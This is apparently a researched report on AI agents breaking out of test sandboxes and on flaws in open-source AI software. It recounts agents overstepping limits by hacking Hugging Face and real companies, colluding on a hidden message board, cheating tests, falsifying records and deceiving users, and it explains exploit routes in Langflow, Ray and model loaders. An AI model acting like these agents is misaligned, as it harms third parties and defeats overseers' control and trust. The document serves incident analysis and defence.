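*The Helpful Agent Problem Part I*, by the vendor Cyera, says official risk lists have a similar gap. According to Cyera, all seven failure types Microsoft added to its list in 2026 assume an attacker. OWASP, a software-security organisation, includes the Replit case in its list, but Cyera argues that the list still treats such failures as exceptions. Cyera has a commercial interest in the problem, but the pattern in InjecAgent supports its argument.

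Some newer tests give agents harmless tasks and check for damage. To catch failures like those at Replit or in Yue's mailbox, a test needs realistic permissions, sessions long enough to trigger compaction, and ordinary hazards such as a shared database. It also has to check the files and accounts afterwards, because the agent may report success after deleting them.

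## Agents that left their tests and entered real systems

AI companies also test whether agents can do deliberate harm, such as breaking into computers. The results help them decide which safeguards a new model needs before release. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went beyond the practice targets in these tests and broke into real organisations' systems.

Many of the tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the tester hides secret data, called a flag, on a practice machine and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should keep it away from outside systems. Testers usually turn off many of the safeguards against hacking that released models have, to measure what the model can do without them, so they rely on the sandbox to protect everyone else.

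### Warning signs at OpenAI

The best-known case began with ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a particular software flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks (22%) that none of the company's models had ever solved. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw couldn't be exploited. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed hopeless.

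The first warning signs came from ordinary training tasks. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an agent that, on 8 May, had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files but had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to get online through a package server, an internal service that supplied agents with software. On 12 May, another agent with a similar problem left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that should have been working alone were communicating through the server.

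By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the internet access around that time. The leaders who handled the later security response did not know how significant the message board was.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages. But the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. Heavy use by the agents crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI then took it offline, cancelled the agents' logins, blocked the flaw they had used and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

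These repairs addressed one way out of the sandbox but not the agents' tendency to look for others. By then, OpenAI had had several chances to notice this tendency.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

By 8 July, agents had regained internet access through a different, previously unknown flaw in the package server and had set up a new message board. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The research model had been in training while the earlier message board existed. OpenAI later found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during one training run that contributed to the model.

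The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test. On 10 July, one of them found 14 logins that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. The next day, agents exploited flaws in how the platform processes datasets and began running their own commands on its servers. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 parts of its live data-processing system, taken full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other services and used two of them to relay traffic or store data.

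Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring and cut the agents off on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company could not identify the model behind it. It had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several login credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

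Safeguards on commercial AI models hampered the investigation. Hugging Face wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but this meant submitting real attack commands, and the commercial models blocked the requests. It instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The company complained that usage policies had restricted the defenders but not the attacker. It advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, though it did not want AI companies to drop their safeguards. Giving known defenders special access in advance would also help, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for this after the incident.

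OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. In the meantime, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 20 July, the company connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and it disclosed this the next day.

### METR's inquiry

OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the agents had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to Hugging Face to obtain the solutions. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded instead in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test was scoring them.

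Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They hoped that records of other test runs at Hugging Face would show how the check worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. In its August account, OpenAI accepts that worries about the scorer led many agents to continue, but still lists the search for solutions as a main cause.

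Both motives amount to cheating, but they affect prevention differently. If the agents had only been looking for answers, keeping the answers off the internet might have removed the incentive to cheat. But agents trying to learn how a test works have a reason to attack any system that might contain information about it.

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share joined in. Whether an agent found the board seems to have mattered more than any difference in willingness. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, some perhaps only briefly.

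Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, a short time for such a complicated event. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, each extremely long. To read them, they relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. They couldn't run the research model that drove the attack, and some of the agents under investigation had falsified parts of their records.

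OpenAI set the inquiry's dates, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the later break-in on OpenAI's own network. The agreed questions also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI responded properly. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR's only payment was about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its wording.

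The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did and wrote, but it can't show whether OpenAI was negligent. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to allow independently led investigations whenever agents cause serious incidents.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took the question of negligence to court by suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading and endangering the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance", a term in state law for something that endangers the community. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

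OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". The alert on 27 June is probably the best evidence for this, because it showed staff that agents in this test were misusing the package server. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents on an unrelated task had also used exposed Hugging Face logins without permission in late May, though it is less clear that anyone at OpenAI knew this at the time. The company could argue that a misused internal server did not make a break-in at another company predictable, but by then it also knew that agents had reached the internet from a sandbox.

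### The Anthropic test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test sessions in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents, across six sessions, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. All three took place in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

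One exercise used a fictional company whose name matched a real website address. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company online and attacked it in four sessions. It extracted login credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In each session, Claude eventually recognised in its written reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts, that the company was real, but it carried on.

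In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network.

In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

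Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR, in sessions that its earlier search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic disclosed this in September and reported that a wider search of 481 million records had found no other case of similar severity.

Six sessions in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This figure does not measure how often Claude attacks real targets when it encounters them, because in many sessions it may never have left the exercise. Two of the three organisations in the July disclosure had not noticed the activity before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

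### Bad settings or bad behaviour

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence that Claude believed it was. The company changed its mind in September and admitted that it had relied too much on Claude's account.

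Researchers got much of the new evidence by restarting a model partway through a recorded session, sometimes after changing what it had seen. When they gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that its surroundings were real, it more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was willing to risk harm to finish its task.

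The same method made the research model's decision to stop look less reassuring, because the model continued the attack on most of the repeat runs. Opus 4.7 responded better to clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and attacked much less often when researchers added them. None of the original instructions had stated which systems Claude was allowed to attack, so clearer instructions might have prevented at least the Opus 4.7 incident.

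Newer models do better but still perform poorly. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far the results apply to real situations, partly because the newer models caused harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

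The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the real problem lies with the test supplier, since the same one was involved in all four incidents. This explains why the models could reach the internet, but not what they did there. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain those actions.

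### Google's three cases

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three organisations in May 2026, also during exercises run by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target again had the same name as a real company and that someone had accidentally left internet access available. Gemini got into one system by guessing passwords and into the other two by using login credentials it found in a public code repository. Models from OpenAI and Meta were involved in similar incidents in Irregular's tests.

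Irregular notified the AI companies in late July, but Google did not publicly confirm the three cases until 18 September, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said Gemini mistook the systems for part of the exercise and stopped once it determined that they belonged to real companies. Google said the incidents caused no damage and did not consider them a case of misalignment.

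Outsiders have little evidence to check this against. Raftari (2026) compares the three companies' cases in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* and notes that the public sources don't identify the organisations or the version of Gemini, and include neither detailed logs nor an independent assessment of the damage. Anthropic's first interpretation of its own incidents was similar to Google's, but it changed after closer study. Google may be right about Gemini, but it hasn't published comparable experiments.

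### Whether this was loss of control

People who call these events a loss of control argue that the agents exceeded their limits, that at least some of them knew it, and that their operators did not stop them in time. The broad definition of the term doesn't require an agent to know it is exceeding its limits. But whether it knew still matters to the argument, because if an agent misunderstood its instructions, the event could be treated as an ordinary accident, like the deletions of databases and emails described earlier.

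| Company | Did agents exceed their limits? | Did they recognise this? | Did the company stop them in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, they broke out of their isolation | Many did, judging by their written reasoning | No, Hugging Face cut them off |
| Anthropic | They attacked real companies, but their instructions didn't define the permitted targets | It varied by model | No, it found out weeks or months later |
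| Google | They entered real systems through an open connection | Only after they had got in, according to Google | No, the model stopped by itself |

OpenAI's agents clearly exceeded their limits. They had to find and exploit unknown flaws to get out of the sandbox, and nobody had authorised them to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic's and Google's models used connections that should have been closed. They still broke a limit, because a task to attack a fictional company doesn't authorise attacks on real ones. However, their operators had neither stated that limit clearly nor enforced it.

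Establishing what an agent knew is harder. Its written reasoning is an imperfect guide, as Anthropic learned with Mythos 5. In OpenAI's case, the agents' actions provide some additional evidence. METR found that many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, and some that read about it on the message board refused to take part. One agent wrote that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused, but it went ahead after another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO".

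Among Anthropic's models, the evidence is strongest for Opus 4.7, which recognised in its reasoning that its target was a real company. But it assumed that the company was part of the exercise, so it may not have recognised that the attack was unauthorised. If Google's account is accurate, the model it describes stopped after learning of its mistake.

None of the companies intervened in time. OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face's servers eight days after it began. Anthropic's incidents did less damage, but it took longer to notice them, and it found the January break-in in August. Each of the sessions involved lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so someone watching the tests live could have stopped them.

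The companies had deliberately turned off safeguards. OpenAI found afterwards that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. The companies produced these findings themselves, and OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. The findings suggest that ordinary customers face a much lower risk, but they don't show that OpenAI was in control of its agents in July, since it had chosen to run them without these protections.

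Defenders of the companies can also point out that the agents had a narrow goal: they were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing anything beyond their assigned exercises. Raftari argues that narrowly pursuing a goal can be enough to cause severe harm, and the break-in at Hugging Face supports this. The narrow goal is more relevant to what agents might do next, because an agent pursuing only a good score has little reason to keep running after the test ends. But some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting logins and access that might be useful to the group, so their goals did not remain entirely narrow.

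It is encouraging that some models stopped, but this is weak evidence of control. Gemini stopped only after entering three organisations' systems, and Anthropic's research model usually continued when researchers repeated the situation. At OpenAI, hundreds of other agents continued the attack after a few had refused.

The broad definition fits the OpenAI case well. It fits Anthropic's incidents if a limit can count without being stated, and it fits Google's case least well because the model corrected itself. None of the cases meets the stricter definition, because people could still regain control. OpenAI began stopping the test runs once it noticed the activity, then deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. The company calls the incident a "warning shot" that shows loss-of-control incidents are possible, but it does not call the incident itself a loss of control.

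### METR's 44 earlier incidents

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unusually serious, but agents had overstepped their limits before. As of June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR began collecting these cases for a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

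Of the 44 incidents, 18 come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR believes most of the public ones happened during real use. In 25 cases, the agent went beyond its task and deceived someone about it. In 5, its deception could have fooled a user even on closer inspection.

The catalogue can't show how often agents misbehave or which company's models are worst. METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests, in which it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Twenty-one of the 24 public cases come from Anthropic's reports on its models, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes. Companies may have missed worse incidents or kept them private. A Claude model also helped grade the incidents' severity.

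METR judges severity partly by how close an incident came to a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without their developer's knowledge or permission. This standard is stricter than the broad definition of loss of control. Some of the 44 incidents approached the severity of a minimal rogue deployment. None involved effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence. METR thought the agents' observed abilities fell well short of what they would need to keep such a deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down.

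METR made that assessment before the Hugging Face attack, which was only a partial test of it. Agents in OpenAI's tests worked together without permission from 8 to 19 July, but for most of that time nobody at OpenAI was trying to shut them down. Hugging Face tried to shut them down and succeeded.

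## Flaws in open-source AI software

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly through flaws in how the platform processes datasets. Many companies run similar software, and much of it is open source. Attackers sometimes plant harmful code in such programs, but code that developers wrote in good faith can also let an intruder in.

### The layers under an AI product

A company building a chatbot to answer customers' questions about its appliances might train or adjust a model with a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow and use Ray to spread the work across many machines. A loader reads the saved model and the datasets from files, and a serving program such as vLLM or Ollama then runs the model.

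The chatbot also needs the manuals. A vector database, such as Chroma, stores each passage of text with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a customer asks a question, the database finds the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's, and the product adds those passages to the model's prompt.

An agent framework such as Langflow lets developers assemble these parts by dragging boxes around a screen. Connectors link the model to outside tools. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to describe tools to a model and pass the model's requests to them. A small program called an MCP server might, for example, let the chatbot look up an order in the company's sales database.

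An agent framework often holds the passwords and API keys it needs to use all the other parts of an AI system. An intruder who takes over the framework may therefore be able to read a company's sales database and run up charges with the company's model provider.

### How the flaws work

Some programs save a model as a file that contains both its numbers and instructions for rebuilding it. Loading the file runs the instructions, so a malicious file can take over the computer that opens it. A file format that stores only numbers avoids this. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a study by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues from the security vendor TrendAI, found that unsafe loading was one of the two main types of flaw in machine-learning frameworks. The software for two of Tencent's image and video models had such flaws, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

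Other programs, such as Ollama, have no login to check who is using them. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but a developer can open it to a network to share a model with colleagues. The developer should then put another program in front of it to check passwords, but many don't.

A third problem comes from features that are meant to execute code or commands. Ray runs the programs that users send it, and some MCP servers run database queries for an agent. These features are useful as long as only authorized people can reach them. Girnus and colleagues found 70 publicly accessible MCP servers with a tool for running any database query. If a server had no further protection, anyone who found it could have copied the database records without exploiting a bug.

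In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to send a request on their behalf. For example, if a chatbot offers to fetch and summarise web pages, an attacker might give it the address of a machine on the company's internal network, which the server can reach but the attacker can't. The security company Bishop Fox (2023) reported a flaw of this kind in Ray, and Ray's developer, Anyscale, fixed it.

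All of these flaws also occur in other software. The most common type in the TrendAI data is cross-site scripting, an old problem in which an attacker's script runs in another person's browser. It accounts for 62 of the 664 AI-related entries with a recorded type, although those 664 are only 11% of the entries that Girnus and colleagues collected. At a 2025 hacking contest in Berlin, participants found seven previously unknown flaws in AI software. Trend Micro, which ran the contest, wrote in its *State of AI Security Report 1H 2025* (2025) that only the targets were specific to AI.

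### Why these projects are prone to flaws

Much AI software is young, and some of it was designed for a closed network where everyone could be trusted. A missing login does little harm in a small laboratory but becomes dangerous when a company copies the same setup to a rented server exposed to the internet.

Langflow's developers wanted people to share what they built with it. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity (2026), in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, explain that its first deployment option offers a public playground where visitors can try a project without an API key. This makes a Langflow server more likely to be open to the internet.

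Many owners also don't update their software after installing it. Girnus and colleagues found that the age of exposed Ollama and Chroma servers closely matched the age of the versions they ran, which suggests that most had never been updated. Of the 1,467 MCP servers they found, 1,227 still used a communication method that the protocol's developers had retired. The researchers suspect that people were copying old tutorials.

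Rapid development can sometimes help security. Contestants in Berlin had working exploits for Ollama but didn't enter them, because the software changed so often that it was a risky target for a contest. Real attackers can still look for old installations. Mature software can also be vulnerable. One team exploited Redis, a long-established database that can also store vectors, because it contained an outdated component.

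AI-written code may be adding to the problem. Girnus and colleagues analysed 19,000 open-source MCP projects and estimated that between 4% and 20% contained exploitable flaws. Of the flaws they classified, 42.6% showed signs of AI-generated code, and they concluded that coding assistants were introducing vulnerabilities. That conclusion depends on how much of the code without flaws was also AI-generated. The closest figure they give is that at least 20% of the projects contained some AI-generated code, which is a share of projects rather than of code.

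### From a Langflow flaw to a destroyed database

CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow's feature for checking users' code, let anyone who could reach the feature run their own code on the server without logging in. Reiter and colleagues at the security vendor VulnCheck date the first evidence of exploitation to 12 April 2025. CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue on 5 May.

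More than a year later, an attacker used it in an extortion attempt. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), written for another vendor, Sysdig, describes the attack. The attacker got into a Langflow server, searched it for passwords and keys, and copied its database. The attacker then used that server to reach the real target, a separate machine running a company's live database.

On the second machine, the attacker logged in as the database administrator, encrypted 1,342 configuration settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom demand. The attacker then deleted whole databases. The attacker's program had displayed the encryption key once without saving it, so paying the ransom would not have restored the settings. A comment in the attacker's code said that the data had already been copied elsewhere, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

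The Langflow flaw was only part of the cause. The victim had also left the database open to the internet, and the attacker had the administrator's password, though Clark doesn't know from where. The Langflow server itself appears to have been a honeypot, a machine that researchers leave open to watch attackers; Clark mentions, for instance, text planted for the attacker to read. If it was a honeypot, the flaw gave the attacker a place to work from, and another vulnerable machine might have served just as well.

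The case also involves misuse of a model. Clark calls it the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. The best evidence for this is the attacker's speed. After one login failed, code that correctly addressed the cause arrived 31 seconds later. However, CyberScoop (2026) notes that the AI agent did not accomplish every step.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes a second Langflow flaw, which became public on the evening of 17 March 2026. The first attack came about 20 hours later. Nobody had published an exploit, but the public warning contained enough detail for attackers to write their own. According to Sysdig, organisations typically take about 20 days to install a fix.

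Sysdig watched attackers enter its own decoy machines, although it described them in its article's subtitle as compromising "Langflow AI pipelines in 20 hours". The attacks came from six internet addresses in two days, and Sysdig thinks four probably belonged to one operator. This is good evidence of how quickly attackers try a new flaw, but it doesn't show how many companies they harmed.

By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck had listed 12 Langflow flaws as exploited, 11 of them added that year. It recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three of the flaws on its own decoys, but its scans found only hundreds of real Langflow servers still vulnerable. One intruder on the decoys collected passwords, and another used the computing power to mine cryptocurrency and then began looking for more targets.

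### Ray and the missing login

Bishop Fox also reported in 2023 that Ray let anyone who could reach it over a network run code without logging in. OSV, Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 but marks it as disputed (*CVE-2023-48022*, 2023), because Anyscale maintains that Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains why the company considered Ray's missing login neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send it, so anyone allowed to send it a request can already run code. Anyscale places the security boundary outside the cluster, the group of machines that Ray coordinates, and expects users to keep strangers out with network controls. The company also worried that a built-in login would give users false confidence, but it accepted that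 reasonable people could disagree and promised to add one as an extra layer of protection.

If a vulnerability is a flaw that breaks a system's security, Anyscale has a fair argument that Ray's lack of protection isn't one, because the company never promised that Ray would protect users from someone inside their own network. Many other programs would also be dangerous if their owners put them on the open internet.

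Many owners of Ray clusters have left them exposed to attack. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, written for the security vendor Oligo, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report that attackers had been hijacking exposed clusters since late 2023. In a campaign they uncovered in November 2025, intruders used other people's clusters to mine cryptocurrency, sometimes shutting down the owners' programs to free up capacity. The intruders looked especially for Nvidia's A100 chips, which cost $3 to $4 an hour each to rent. At that price, renting eight chips for a month would cost roughly $17,000 to $23,000.

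Later that month, Anyscale released a version of Ray with an optional login that was off by default. VulnCheck, which can issue CVE numbers, created a new entry for this default setting, but withdrew it less than a week later at the request of the catalogue's organisers. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the entry conflicted with the 2023 one and did not describe a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model. The 2023 entry, which covers Ray's missing login, is still in the catalogue and is rated critical.

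Anyscale and its critics are partly answering different questions. Anyscale is right that the code does what its developers intended, but a hospital that runs Ray mainly wants to know whether strangers can use its machines, and on an exposed cluster they can. The CVE entry helps the hospital because security tools search for CVEs, although for two years no new version solved the problem.

Calling the missing login a vulnerability seems reasonable once the makers know that thousands of people are using the software unsafely and that they could change the default. By the time VulnCheck filed its entry, Anyscale itself was recommending the login and planning to turn it on by default. A hijacked cluster is a security incident whichever side of the dispute is right, because a stranger has taken over somebody's computers.

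### What the count of AI vulnerabilities includes

Girnus and colleagues counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs published in 2025, up 34.6% from 1,583 in 2024. CVEs for all software rose by 17.9% over the same period, from 40,844 to 48,164. Despite their faster growth, AI-related CVEs made up only 4.4% of the 2025 total.

The count depends on what qualifies as AI-related. The researchers searched the catalogue for keywords, then had a language model check the results and sort them into eight overlapping categories. The largest category, graphics processors and other AI hardware, accounts for 51.4% of the entries from 2018 to 2025. Many of these concern Nvidia's drivers, which also run on computers not used for AI. The total is therefore a poor measure of flaws in open-source AI software.

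The model also seems to have sorted a few entries incorrectly. Of the 102 entries in the MCP category, 95 date from 2025 and none from 2024, so the other seven must be older than the protocol itself, which Anthropic published in November 2024.

The individual categories are more informative. The table shows, according to TrendAI, their growth from 2024 to 2025 and the share of all entries since 2018 rated high or critical in severity (a score of 7 or above).

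| Category | Growth, 2024 to 2025 | High or critical, 2018 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors and AI hardware | 21.6% | 18.0% |
| Machine-learning frameworks | 52.2% | 32.9% |
| Language-model tools and applications | 80.4% (419 to 756) | 45.1% |
| Agents | 255.4% (74 to 263) | 40.5% |
| MCP servers | From 0 to 95 | 38.2% |
| All AI-related entries | 34.6% | 26.2% |

The newer kinds of software have the fastest growth and a larger share of severe flaws. In 2025, 641 AI-related entries (30%) scored high or critical. The share in 2024 was 31%, so the number of flaws grew without an increase in their average severity. TrendAI's headline figure of "nearly half" excludes the many entries without a score.

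A rising count can also mean that more people are looking for flaws. AI-related CVEs jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, mainly because Google audited TensorFlow. Girnus and colleagues call that spike artificial, and the audit probably made TensorFlow safer. Girnus and colleagues argue that the 2025 increase is different because it covers several categories. This rules out a single audit as the cause, but researchers may have become interested in many AI products at once.

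### Servers open to the internet

Anyone can search for exposed servers with Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. Between September and mid-December 2025, Girnus and colleagues used it to find nearly 230,000 servers that seemed to be running Ollama at some point. About half of them, more than 113,000, were confirmed because they responded to simple queries as an Ollama server should.

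Trend Micro had found just over 3,000 open Ollama servers in November 2024 and more than 10,000 by mid-2025. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain because a search over several months includes servers that were online only briefly, whereas the earlier counts may have been snapshots.

Lumelsky and Elbaz reported more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers in November 2025, but that count included some decoys, and they don't say how many servers they confirmed. If only half were genuine, as with Ollama, there would be about 115,000. Their account of the growth is also inconsistent, since they describe a tenfold rise in one place but elsewhere say they originally saw only "a few thousand".

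The possible harm from an exposed server depends on what the server does. Strangers can use an open Ollama server at its owner's expense or replace its model with a malicious one. An open vector database may expose the documents stored in it. Girnus and colleagues found 2,500 exposed servers running Chroma, a vector database, and had a language model classify a sample of their contents without keeping any of the data. The model identified personal details and company data, but nobody checked the results, and the researchers advise taking them "with a large pinch of salt".

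### Flaws that attackers have used

VulnCheck keeps its own list of exploited flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that VulnCheck added 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, of which 28 (5.7%) were in AI products. Website software accounted for a third of the list. A longer version, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), names products from 18 projects and companies, including Ollama, Ray, OpenClaw and the workflow tool n8n. Seven of the 28 flaws were in Langflow.

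CISA's official catalogue contains fewer AI flaws. By August 2026 it had at least seven, six in Langflow and one in Ray. The Ray entry is for a different flaw from the missing login. In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Saglam (2026) writes for Anyscale that CISA added this flaw on 17 August and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. A fixed version of Ray had been available for almost nine months.

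CISA's list is probably too short to measure attacks. Attackers used 61 of the 495 flaws against VulnCheck's decoys, and only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list. But VulnCheck's longer list isn't a count of victims either. A flaw can qualify because someone used it against a decoy, and ten of the 28 AI flaws had been used against VulnCheck's own decoys.

### When AI finds the flaws

People now use AI models to search for flaws, which increases the number of CVEs without making the software any worse. CVEs for all software rose by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Garrity, while newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 were exploited within a month, similar to earlier periods. That number should have risen too if attackers had been using the extra flaws as quickly as the old ones.

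Garrity also tracked 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI, and attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%). Garrity considers this close to the 1.4% rate for all flaws and concludes that AI-discovered flaws are no more likely to be exploited. But the two percentages measure different things, because the 1.4% is the number of newly exploited flaws, including some several years old, divided by the number of new CVEs.

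A fairer comparison would use only recent flaws. Dividing the 495 exploited flaws by the 1.4% rate gives about 35,000 CVEs for the half-year. At most about 350 of the exploited flaws were less than a year old, so the rate for new CVEs was no higher than about 1%. AI-discovered flaws may therefore be slightly more likely to be exploited than other recent ones. With only 14 cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. It could also be due to the choice of targets, if researchers pointed their models at widely used programs such as Windows and Linux, which attackers also prefer.

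The largest known search began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The project gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers got similar tools. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings. Garrity could connect only 126 of them to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those 126.

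Garrity takes the small number of CVEs as a sign that the dangers of AI-discovered flaws have been overhyped. Some of the 23,019 findings may be duplicates, false alarms or too minor to matter. But the small number could also mean that repair is slow. Anthropic's public ledger covers 1,611 findings, and Garrity (2026) counted only 27 released patches in it by 21 July. The real number may be higher, since Anthropic had not updated the ledger after launching it in May, and developers often publish a CVE together with a fix.

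An unrepaired flaw may remain dangerous even if nobody has published it, because an attacker with a comparable model could find it independently. Finding flaws faster therefore helps defenders only if they can also repair them faster. Developers still have to check AI-written fixes, as the tests by Heldt and colleagues showed, and volunteers maintain many open-source projects in their spare time.

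One exploited Glasswing flaw is not enough evidence to judge how dangerous the model is. Few flaws may be exploited because the programme works well and developers repair most of them before attackers learn of them, or because the flaws were never worth exploiting. To determine which explanation is right, researchers would need to know how severe the flaws were and how many were fixed before publication, and Anthropic has released little of this information.

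### Whether open code is safer

Supporters of open-source software argue that more people can find and fix its flaws. Bishop Fox didn't need Anyscale's permission to study Ray, and Girnus and colleagues could examine the code of 19,000 MCP projects. Customers of closed software often have to trust the supplier, as Microsoft's customers did after EchoLeak.

Anyone can check open-source code for flaws, but a small project may have thousands of users and no reviewers. Attackers can read the code too, and AI models have made this easier for both attackers and defenders. A public fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. Closed code offers only a little protection against this, since the exploited flaws that people had found with AI include some in Windows and in commercial software from BeyondTrust.

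The security of AI software may depend more on who installs the fixes than on who can read the code. When researchers published the Ray flaws in 2023, Anyscale changed its own servers to protect customers who ran Ray on its service, much as Microsoft did with Copilot. People who ran the same open-source code themselves had to learn of the flaws, install a new version and close off their own networks.

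## Malicious packages, models and plug-ins

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a package, model or plug-in that they chose to install. Installing the newest version of a program is usually good advice because it contains the latest fixes, but in a supply-chain attack the new version may be the dangerous one.

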